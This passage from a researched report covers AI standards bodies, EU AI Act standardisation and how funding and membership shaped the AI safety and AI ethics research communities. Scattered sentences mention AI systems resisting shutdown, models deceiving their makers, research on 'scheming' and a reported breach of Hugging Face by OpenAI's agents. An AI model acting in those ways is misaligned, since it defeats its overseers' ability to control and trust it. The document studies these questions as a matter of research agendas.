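Nobody has to follow a standard just because ISO or the IEEE published it. But a hospital can refuse to buy a care robot unless the maker has a certificate from an independent auditor, and a small maker may then have little choice but to get one. Insurers can also charge more for uncertified products or decline to cover them. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods in the United States, began in 1894 with money from fire insurers.

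Courts also use standards in negligence cases, as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Following a standard helps a defendant, but the defendant can still lose. In 1928 two American tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Their crews had no working radios to receive the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios. An appeals court held the owners liable in 1932 anyway, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

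Finally, legislators can refer to a standard in a law. A Texas law of 2025 gives some companies a defence if they substantially comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The European Union has gone much further since 1985, with product laws that state only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to "harmonised" standards, which the European Commission requests from European standards bodies. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it has met the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

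### Ethically Aligned Design

More than a hundred people in eight committees wrote the first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), and the public had until March 2017 to comment. The committee on embedded values proposed that designers identify the norms of the community a system will affect, build those norms into the system, and then evaluate whether the system's norms are compatible with the community's. It listed difficulties including conflicting norms and data biases that disadvantage certain groups. The committee on AGI and superintelligence warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable, and that adding safety to such systems later may be hard.

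Machine ethics, fairness and the control of AGI appeared in a single document in 2016, and AGI had its own chapter and committee. The IEEE had already approved three standards projects connected with the initiative: P7000 on ethical concerns in system design, P7001 on transparency and P7002 on data privacy. (The "P" marks a project still in progress.) None of the three was about AGI, perhaps because committees usually standardise what engineers already know how to do.

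IEEE 7001, published in 2021, has transparency scales that an inspector can apply fairly directly. A system is rated from level 0 to level 5 for each of several groups, such as users and accident investigators. For users, a manual is enough for level 1, while level 3 requires the system to explain its most recent action when a user asks.

### What IEEE 7000 would require of the robot's maker

IEEE 7000, also published in 2021, is a standard for how a company works. The maker of the home-care robot, for example, might want to conform to it.

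The team first assigns roles, including a "value lead" who guides the ethical discussions. It then describes how it expects people to use the robot and identifies everyone the robot may affect, including the patient, the nurse, and the daughter, who may never touch it.

The team then asks these people what they value. It has to apply several ethical theories to the question, considering what good and harm the robot might do, how it might affect people's character, and which duties it might breach. The team records the values in a register and ranks them, with senior managers involved. For this robot, the patient's health and her freedom to refuse would both be near the top.

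Next, the team turns the values into requirements. "She can refuse a tablet without pressure" might become "the robot asks no more than once until a nurse has checked the packet", which a tester can verify. The team also assesses the risk that the design will violate any of the values, and changes the design if necessary. Throughout, it has to keep records and explain its choices to the people affected.

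This answers several criticisms that engineering ethicists and fairness researchers would make of the robot. Somebody has to ask the patients, and managers can't easily claim later that nobody raised the problem. But although IEEE 7000 makes a company's choices visible, the company could follow every step, rank the number of doses taken above patients' freedom to refuse them, and still conform.

### Ethical hazards and safety functions

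In April 2016, the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots. BS 8611 extended the safety engineer's hazard analysis from physical injury to "ethical harm", which covers damage to people's psychological wellbeing, society and the environment. The ethical hazards in the guide include deception, loss of privacy, and people's tendency to become too attached to a robot or trust it too much.

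BS 8611 is unusual in combining system safety with robot ethics, and its writers included philosophers as well as engineers. Under the standard, a patient who gives in to a robot's repeated urging to take a tablet has been harmed, even if the tablet was the right one. Its weakness is that it gives only recommendations, so an auditor has no requirements to certify a robot against.

Most robot makers would have known the older functional-safety standards better. Functional safety concerns the parts of a machine that must work to keep people safe, such as a switch that stops a robot's arm when it touches someone. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the general standard, IEC 61508, in the late 1990s. Engineers assign each safety function one of four integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, level 2 means fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours (about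 114 years), and each higher level permits a tenth of the rate of the level below it.

Engineers can't test a robot for 114 years, so they calculate the hardware's failure rate from the known failure rates of its components. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead prescribes methods for developing it, which become stricter at higher levels. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at level 2 and above. Carmakers have their own version, ISO 26262, in which the level depends on how severe an injury could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver could control it.

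These standards mainly covered malfunctions, which left out accidents like the Tesla crash in Florida. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, addresses this gap for cars by covering hazards that arise when every component works but the function isn't good enough for the situation. This is close to what Leveson had argued for, although the standard still concentrates on the vehicle and its driver and largely leaves out the company's managers.

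### Managing the organisation

ISO and the IEC set up a joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, which send delegations of company staff, academics and officials. In 2019 Peter Cihon, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, urged leading AI laboratories and researchers to take part in such committees, so at least some people concerned with existential risk saw early that the committees were important.

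SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that follows it sets a policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and audits itself regularly. It can also pay an outside auditor for a certificate. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate covers how a company runs its AI work, not whether any particular model is safe.

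The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after Congress told it to write one. NIST's staff wrote the framework themselves, using workshops and public comments on successive drafts. It groups the work under four headings:

- Govern: decide who is responsible for risk and how the organisation will handle it.
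- Map: work out where the system will operate and whom it may affect.
- Measure: test and track the risks.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and do so.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers safety, security, privacy and harmful bias together, and explicitly treats AI systems as sociotechnical. It is voluntary, and companies decide how much risk to tolerate. Because NIST is a government agency, its work is open to political direction. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

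| Body | Who writes | Main documents | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Volunteers, who usually take part as individuals | *Ethically Aligned Design*, P7000 series | Voluntary |
| British Standards Institution | Engineers, philosophers, users | BS 8611 | Guidance only |
| IEC and ISO safety committees | National delegations, with many industry engineers | IEC 61508, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | Voluntary, but buyers and regulators often expect them |
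| SC 42 | National delegations | ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certificates |
| NIST | Government staff | AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, though some laws refer to it |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts whom European national bodies appoint | EN 18286 | Legal effect after the Commission cites it |

### European standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or act as safety components in products. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The Act leaves most of the detail on how to do this to harmonised standards.

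Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, formed a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025.

Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the committee's size and diversity, which slowed consensus. He also points out that the EU wanted standards in areas that had no established practice. JTC 21 therefore had to work out some of the methods as it went along.

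Existing international standards didn't fill the gap. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management and found it unsuitable, partly because the two define risk differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while in the Act it is the probability and severity of harm. If the care agency's robots wrongly press a few patients but nobody complains, the risk to the agency's objectives may be small even though the patients are seriously harmed.

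In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. CEN and CENELEC also shortened the procedure, making the public enquiry its last step. The law firm CMS reports that supporters thought this balanced urgency with transparency, while critics thought it weakened the principle of consensus. Some of the drafters expected it to do serious harm.

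The Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but most of the standards would not have existed by then, so the EU postponed the duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July and published on 24 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) also attributes the delay to several countries being slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. If the home-care robot counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment, its maker probably has until August 2028 to comply.

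The first standard was ready that same July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it sets requirements for a quality management system, the procedures a provider uses to keep its AI systems within the law. The standard took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that a provider that follows EN 18286 now gets a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, but not with the articles on risk management, data or human oversight. The committee was still working on the other standards in late October.

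The Commission hadn't yet requested standards for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's researchers note that the Commission instead points companies to a code of practice, which doesn't give them a presumption of conformity. European standards are therefore furthest away for the systems that worry AI safety researchers most.

### Should a standards committee decide about rights?

In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius suggested that the real rule-making under the AI Act would take place in standardisation. Bias illustrates their concern. The Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and someone has to decide which test they should use. The COMPAS dispute showed that reasonable tests can conflict, and engineers aren't trained to decide which one a defendant is entitled to.

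Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, have tests that give objectively verifiable results, and avoid interpreting the law. A committee can probably meet all three conditions for a rule about the strength of a bolt, but for a rule about discrimination, any test precise enough to meet the first two already interprets the law.

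It is hard to find out who makes these choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. It later complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that more than half of the experts in a March 2025 questionnaire were from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or were independent.

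Both counts could be right if they classify consultants differently, because a self-employed consultant may describe herself as independent. In the Digi.no article *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, one committee member mentions advising clients on complying with the Act and leading the Norwegian group that comments on risk management and bias. Such a person could reasonably be counted either way. Outsiders can't check because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the member list there gives only the national body that appointed each expert.

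Attending meetings for years takes money, so a head count would partly reflect who can afford to take part. The European Trade Union Confederation gets about €366,000 a year from the EU for its standards work in all fields, while a large technology company can assign several employees to a single committee.

Defenders of the system reply that it is open to anyone willing to do the work. The Commission notes that unions and consumer groups sit on JTC 21, and that an organisation representing small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the European consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry. The Commission also argues that companies must take part because they have the technical knowledge and will use the standards.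 If the Commission's conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups applied, no provider of AI systems could join.

Public authorities also keep some power over the standards. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard or write its own "common specifications" instead. After it has cited one, the Parliament or a member state can object formally, and the Commission may then withdraw the citation. Companies may comply with the Act without using the standards.

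These powers mostly apply late in the process. By the time the public sees a draft, the working group has made its main choices, and the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard fits the law. Refusing a standard would also leave companies without one. In 2026, legislators changed the date of their law partly because a committee hadn't finished its work, which suggests that the lack of a standard creates considerable pressure.

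The objection therefore seems largely right about where the decisions are made, but that doesn't mean engineers should withdraw from standards work. Legislators could settle the most contested choices themselves, such as which measure of bias matters for which use, and leave the measuring to the committee. That would be slower and expose them to criticism, which may be one reason they delegated the choices.

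Publishing who sits on the committee and what it discussed would be much easier. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub, a British programme that follows such work, built a public tracker of the AI Act standards because people had needed access to meetings or fragments of their minutes to get a clear picture. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that this doesn't apply to drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied that the court hadn't decided that point.

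On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standards. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that the regulation would cut the average time to develop a standard from about six years to four, increase transparency and make some standards free to read. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it. On 27 November the Ombudsman, Anjinho, pressed the Commission for more openness in the work on AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding.

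## How funding, recruitment and membership shaped the agenda

Both the European Commission and its critics counted the experts on the AI standards committee because they assumed that members' backgrounds affect what a standard requires. Many people similarly believe that who joins a research field and who pays them affect which problems the field studies. Plenty of evidence fits this claim, but much of it would look the same if the claim were false.

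### Selection, training and funding

A laboratory might publish ten papers on whether a home-care robot would resist being switched off and none on whether it pesters patients. The reason may be selection, if the people who applied for jobs there already worried about robots resisting shutdown. It may be training, if new researchers arrived with no strong views and their supervisors taught them that resisting shutdown was a deep problem and pestering a trivial one. Or it may be funding, if researchers proposed both projects and a donor paid only for the work on shutdown.

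Each mechanism should produce different evidence. If selection shaped the agenda, people should have held their concerns before they joined, whereas if training did, their interests should have changed afterwards. If funding matters, topics should change when funding changes, even where the same people stay.

Funding can shape a field without corrupting anyone. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, recall that tobacco companies paid for research into subjects such as heredity and cancer. The scientists could do this work honestly, but the companies' lawyers then cited it as evidence that doctors were still unsure about smoking.

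### How AI safety finds its researchers

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with each dollar or hour. Its early causes included malaria nets and deworming. Many members later came to think that AI might endanger all of humanity, and that one more researcher would make an unusually large difference because hardly anyone was working on the problem. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, estimates that effective altruists are a small part of global health work but dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up so early.

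*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and documents to describe how people in AI safety formed an "epistemic community", one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines four ways they built it: online community and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prizes.

They illustrate how the online community works with an imagined computer science undergraduate who is interested in ethics. She joins a student group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company, where she reads forum papers on safety in her spare time. Career advisers such as 80,000 Hours, an organisation that grew out of effective altruism, have steered people towards AI safety for years. On the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the technical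 discussion takes place, even a newcomer with a job in alignment has to earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good work on its more open parent site, LessWrong.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive affect how people work as well as what they work on. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write. Researchers who do write often post their papers online first, because even a fast conference takes about three months. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in machine-learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

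In 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimate of the risk from AGI. A sceptic could have won, but only by answering the fund's question in terms of its probabilities.

Ahmed and her co-authors were describing a rival community. Ahmed had worked for the AI Now Institute, according to Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. The journal *First Monday* published the study in a special issue whose editors, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, think a few industrialists constrain what computer scientists can say in print. These ties don't make the description wrong, and AI safety researchers would recognise most of it. A bigger difficulty is that fairness researchers also built their field with workshops and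 influential books. And a student may pick up *Superintelligence* because she is already worried. Ahmed and her colleagues give good evidence that the community trains its members, but no good evidence of how much the training changes them.

### What the money pays for

Open Philanthropy, the best-known funder of AI safety, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Transformer reports that the funder had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on "transformative AI". In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. Russell had already been making his argument about AI safety in public, but the grant paid for students, some of whom would probably have written their theses on something else.

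The field is still small. Stephen McAleese estimated in posts on LessWrong that about 400 people worked in it full-time in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research. He counted the staff of organisations known for this work, so the figures miss many academics. The number of people who want to join has grown much faster. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with established researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's. Donors close to effective altruism pay for much of this training.

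Older recruits seem to find it harder to enter the field. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, consulting and operations describe the move as the most complicated career change they had made. Knowing the person hiring helps a great deal. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research group, told Transformer that he has to vet a stranger from the internet, whereas someone he already knows is "so much easier". Employers who hire this way will tend to get people who have read the same things they have.

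Governments became important employers in 2023. Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, the United States founded its own institute, and by November 2024 ten members had formed an international network. Some staff came from the existing community. Paul Christiano, for example, had worked at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center before becoming head of safety at the American institute.

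In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government, which funds the institute, had openly removed a subject from its agenda while the staff stayed. But bias had never been the institute's main work, so the announcement may have changed its description more than its research.

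The collapse of FTX in November 2022 was a harsher test, because a large source of money disappeared within days. If the agenda had depended on that money, AI safety should have shrunk or moved on to other subjects, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". This is some evidence that the members' own convictions mattered more than any one donor. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because other donors remained and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which brought in new people and money for different reasons.

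AI ethics has its own funders. The Ford and MacArthur foundations helped pay for Timnit Gebru's institute after she left Google, and in October 2025 a group of ten foundations, including MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI in areas such as democracy, education and labour. Both communities therefore have substantial funding, though these sums cover different periods and purposes and can't be compared directly.

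### The argument about insularity

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked about the community's mistakes, the experts most often complained that it argued too theoretically and was too insular. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the testing organisation METR, drew a comparison with climate change, saying that if people very worried about it had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might suspect that something was going wrong.

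The 17 respondents didn't agree on a remedy. Some wanted the field to be less extreme and less theoretical, while others wanted it to be more independent of the AI companies and more concerned with policy. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a forum post about the same interviews, noticed this split and thought each group was probably complaining about the other. The sample was small and wasn't meant to be representative, but it suggests that insiders' views were less uniform than the word "insular" implies.

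Transformer published an article about the complaint in late 2025. Unusually, the article criticises a network that includes the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving. It describes researchers, grant-makers and company staff who work in the same few buildings, share houses and marry one another. METR, which evaluates companies' models, has hired people from those companies and from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled these conflicts of interest in good faith.

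The article's best example of an effect on research is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the individual parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for it misguided and attributes it to Anthropic's leaders and the grant-makers around them. University researchers in language processing complain that newcomers reinvent methods already in the academic literature. Two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote that some colleagues had joined in anyway because students need advisers, "there is free pizza", and funders need grant recipients.

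Hendrycks may be right about why interpretability is popular, but its popularity doesn't prove his explanation. People might reasonably want to look inside a system they don't understand, whoever funds the work. The community's enthusiasm also doesn't determine what every laboratory does, as Google DeepMind cut back some of its interpretability work in late 2025.

A second group of critics worried about how researchers interpreted their results. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own ends, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find language and read too much into what the animals did. Summerfield and colleagues warned that scheming researchers, a small group of friends who already expect AI to go rogue, could make the same mistake. The comparison is a good reason for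 stricter experiments, but it can't show that a particular finding is false, and OpenAI's agents did breach Hugging Face.

Defenders of the community have a reasonable case that peer review is slow. Reviewing is also unpaid, and some overworked academics have handed the job to ChatGPT. Academia has cliques and couples too. The safety researchers were on their own for about a decade mainly because most academics considered them "very fringe", in Krueger's words.

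By April 2026 the debate about who should join the movement covered the public as well as other scientists. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. A 2025 survey found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in technical AI safety. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, wants the movement to join forces with people angry about jobs, surveillance and data centres. He argues that organised voters will shape any law Congress passes, and that if the community stays out of politics, its concerns will be left out.

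Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks such a coalition would end up dropping existential risk, which ranked last among the public's worries about AI in the same survey. He would rather protect the field's reputation for expertise. McCoy and Leicht disagree about strategy, but both assume that new members would change the agenda.

### What researchers at FAccT study

The community around FAccT has examined itself more systematically. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) classified the 224 papers from the 2018 to 2021 conferences. A paper could count under several headings. Fairness came up in 69% of papers, transparency and accountability in 26% each, and long-term impact in 17%. The study classed 61% as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, arts and social science, and 10% as law.

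Most of the papers on fairness compared outcomes between groups, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, and few examined whether the procedure was fair. Work on accountability mostly proposed audits and industry standards and had little on how a regulator might enforce anything. This is roughly what one would expect from a conference of computer scientists, but legal and social papers became more common over the four years. Because the classification covered papers rather than people, it doesn't show whether new kinds of author brought the new subjects or existing authors changed their interests.

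Laufer and colleagues also emailed 918 authors, reviewers and organisers, of whom 60 (6.5%) replied. Three-quarters of the respondents said they had expertise in science or engineering. Of the 54 who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". With so few replies, these percentages may be quite inaccurate, but a complete survey would probably not find many conservatives.

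*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined whose data researchers used in papers at the FAccT conference. Of 416 papers from 2018 to 2022, 128 had human participants whose country was clear. The study compared these 128 with papers from CHI, the main conference on how people use computers.

| Participants | FAccT (128 papers) | CHI (1,076 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Only from Western countries | 84% | 76% |
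| Only from non-Western countries | 7% | 18% |
| From both | 9% | 6% |

In 63% of the FAccT papers, every participant was American. One possible reason is that American authors study Americans. There is good evidence of this pattern at CHI, where an earlier study found that 81% of papers drew participants from the authors' own country. At FAccT, Septiandri and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the range of participants between papers with authors from several countries and other papers, but only 32 papers had such authors, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Participants' nationality also need not change the research question, since the same question can be studied in Brazilian or American patients.

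In a 2022 study, Abeba Birhane and colleagues read four years of papers from FAccT and AIES and recorded whether each dealt with concrete uses or people's experience, whether it considered groups that AI harms, and whether it named them. They concluded that most papers had commendable aims but treated the effects on marginalised groups superficially. That judgement depends on what one expects of a paper. Chouldechova's equation about error rates, for instance, would be just as true and useful if she had never named a group.

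### Company money in AI ethics

Young and colleagues blame part of this neglect on technology companies, which sponsor FAccT and employ some of its organisers. Their main example is a 2021 paper about Pymetrics, a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Researchers at Northeastern University audited the software for fairness. Pymetrics paid them and gave them its source code, and they agreed to test only criteria the company supplied. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive.

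This is clear evidence that a company affected the scope of one study. An audit on these terms was never going to address whether employers should screen people this way at all. This doesn't mean the results were wrong, and outsiders rarely get to see such code on any terms. A single paper, which Young and her co-authors chose because it was striking, also can't show how common the arrangement is.

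Medicine has better evidence of how funding affects research. Many comparisons of company-sponsored and independent drug trials have found that sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often. This can happen even when the trials are rigorous, because a company can publish selectively or choose a convenient question. Similar comparisons would be hard to make in AI ethics, where few pairs of studies address the same question with different funders. The best general figure from Young and colleagues is that a large majority of AI ethics faculty at leading American computer science departments have taken money from big technology companies. This figure establishes the financial connection but doesn't measure its effect on their research.

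The people involved are also hard to sort into camps. Microsoft (2022), a sponsor of that year's conference, announced that it had 17 accepted papers and listed Alexandra Chouldechova and Solon Barocas among its people on the steering committee. Both were known for fairness research before they worked for Microsoft, so the company selected people who already had this concern. FAccT's *EC Funding Disclosure* shows that the philosopher Seth Lazar has received research money from both Google and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. FAccT responded to the complaints by examining its rules. Its *Sponsorship Policy Review* (2023) lists a letter of concern and the paper by Young and colleagues among the material considered.

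The strongest evidence of company influence concerns employees. Google's dispute with Gebru is the best-known case. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of communications, policy and legal staff who read papers before publication and mostly commented on how they would look. People who expected a refusal didn't start the project. He was speaking anonymously about a former employer, which is a reason for some caution, but he describes much the same thing as Gebru, who worked at a different company and belongs to a different community.

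### How red lines became "critical concerns"

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group to write ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that only four of its 52 members were ethicists and that industry had far too much influence. He and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning specialist at the retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", things Europe should never do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, and, in principle, systems people can no longer understand or control.

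Metzinger says that the chairman, a former president of Nokia, gently asked whether the group could drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and others who wanted a positive vision then insisted on removing "red lines" altogether. The published guidelines use the term "critical concerns" instead.

The wording is on record, but the account of how it came about comes from Metzinger, a disappointed participant. Even if he is right, members' professions don't explain everything. Bergmann, who came from industry, helped write the red lines. In June 2019 the same group, with the same few ethicists, recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals, and the AI Act later prohibited social scoring. The members may have found it easier to recommend a ban to legislators than to put one in guidelines that companies were supposed to adopt voluntarily. Metzinger's account is still good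 evidence about the guidelines, because he reports who objected, to which words, and what the group printed afterwards.

### Do engineers and philosophers see AGI differently?

If training matters, engineers and philosophers should write about the same subject differently. One social scientist tested this on 81 articles and books about the ethics of AGI, collected in 2019. About half came from an engineering database and half from a philosophy database. The researcher stated some expectations in advance, then looked for recurring positions in the texts.

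Authors in the engineering group were keener on letting technical experts govern AGI, while those in the philosophy group preferred democratic control, as the researcher had expected. The engineers also had more faith that an AGI could discover moral facts. The researcher had expected them to judge actions by their consequences, but they favoured rules and duties more than the philosophers did. The explanation offered afterwards is that computers follow rules, but the opposite result could have been explained just as plausibly by saying that engineers like to calculate.

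The sorting is also a problem, because who counted as an engineer depended on the databases, and works by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are quoted for both sides. Both groups agreed that the ethics of AGI is mainly about existential risk, but the search terms included "superintelligence", a word that people worried about existential risk are especially likely to use. Much of the agreement may therefore come from how the works were selected. The difference over governance is more believable, though it could mean that engineering attracts people who already trust experts rather than teaching them to.

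### New capabilities, scandals and convenient data

Progress in AI is a good explanation for the growth of AI safety research. Saphra says the subject is now a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and the rush to MATS followed ChatGPT, years after Open Philanthropy had begun making large grants. But progress in AI can't explain why Yudkowsky and Bostrom took up the subject when machines could do very little. It also can't easily explain why the two communities asked different questions about the same systems. When large language models arrived, Gebru and Bender wrote about their costs and their data, while AI safety researchers asked whether a model might deceive its makers. That difference is better explained by who belonged to each community and what they had learned to look for.

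Scandals matter. ProPublica's report on COMPAS gave fairness researchers a famous case, and 21 of the 128 papers in Septiandri and colleagues' sample used the COMPAS data. But the most popular dataset, used in 23 papers, was a table of incomes from the American census of the 1990s, and the third, used in 13, was a set of records on 1,000 German borrowers. Neither had caused a scandal. Anyone can download all three datasets, and each lists people's characteristics next to an outcome, as a test of group fairness requires.

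Convenience explains much of what FAccT studied. Seventy per cent of those 128 papers used only ready-made datasets, and interviewing people who have lost their benefits takes much longer than downloading a table. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was similarly biased towards what researchers could readily test. But what counts as convenient depends partly on who the members are. A computer scientist finds a table of borrowers convenient because she has learned to work with tables, while an anthropologist might find it easier to spend a month in a benefits office.

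Most of the evidence that funding, recruitment and membership shaped the agenda is correlational. The composition studies found that computer scientists do computer science and Americans study Americans, but selection, training and available data could all produce these patterns. Two narrower claims have better support. Employers can stop or discourage particular research, as they did at Google and apparently at OpenAI, and a sponsor can limit the questions an audit covers, as Pymetrics did. The evidence is better in these cases because we know what the employer or sponsor did and what the researchers would otherwise have been free to do.

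MATS turns away many applicants who are nearly as good as those it accepts, so comparing the two groups a few years later could show whether training changes researchers' interests. If those who narrowly got in had moved towards their mentors' problems and those who narrowly missed out had not, the programme would have changed their interests. If both groups were working on much the same problems, they had probably chosen them before they applied.

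## How separate the communities are, measured

Whatever draws researchers into AI ethics or AI safety should also affect whom they write papers with. Since late 2025, three teams have tried to measure the separation between the two communities by counting authors, papers and words. The communities are separate, but less so than the most quoted figures suggest.

### Who writes with whom

In a co-authorship network, each researcher is a point, and a link joins two researchers who have written a paper together. Homophily is the share of links that join members of the same group.

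If ten researchers have ten links between them, and eight of those links join people in the same community, homophily is 80%. Whether that is high depends on the sizes of the communities. Ten people can form 45 pairs. If five of them work on safety and five on ethics, 20 of the 45 pairs fall within a community, so choosing partners at random would give about 44%, and 80% shows a strong preference for one's own community. If nine work on safety and one on ethics, 36 of the 45 pairs fall within a community, so random choice would also give 80%, and the figure shows no preference.

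In a real network a few people have very many co-authors, so researchers usually estimate the effect of chance by computer. They either keep every link and reassign the community labels at random, or keep each person's number of links and randomly change who is linked to whom. Statisticians call these randomised networks null models. If the real network has higher homophily than nearly all of a thousand randomised ones, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

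### The 83% figure

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences were on machine learning or language processing, two were FAccT and AIES, and one was on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They searched for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact". In a trial, the search found 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% and 56%. They therefore had a language model check the 11,831 papers that matched, and it kept 6,442.

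The study scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Each author's score combined the scores of their papers. The study excluded authors with only one paper, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This removed 78% of the authors and left 4,564.

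Homophily among these authors was 83.1%, which Roytburg and Miller describe as the share of collaborations between authors who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. In a second network, which links papers that share an author, homophily was 71.2%.

That description can't be right, because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could not have written a paper together, because all its keywords would have to come from the safety list and all of them from the ethics list. Every link between the communities must therefore involve at least one mixed author, so the count must have included mixed authors somehow.

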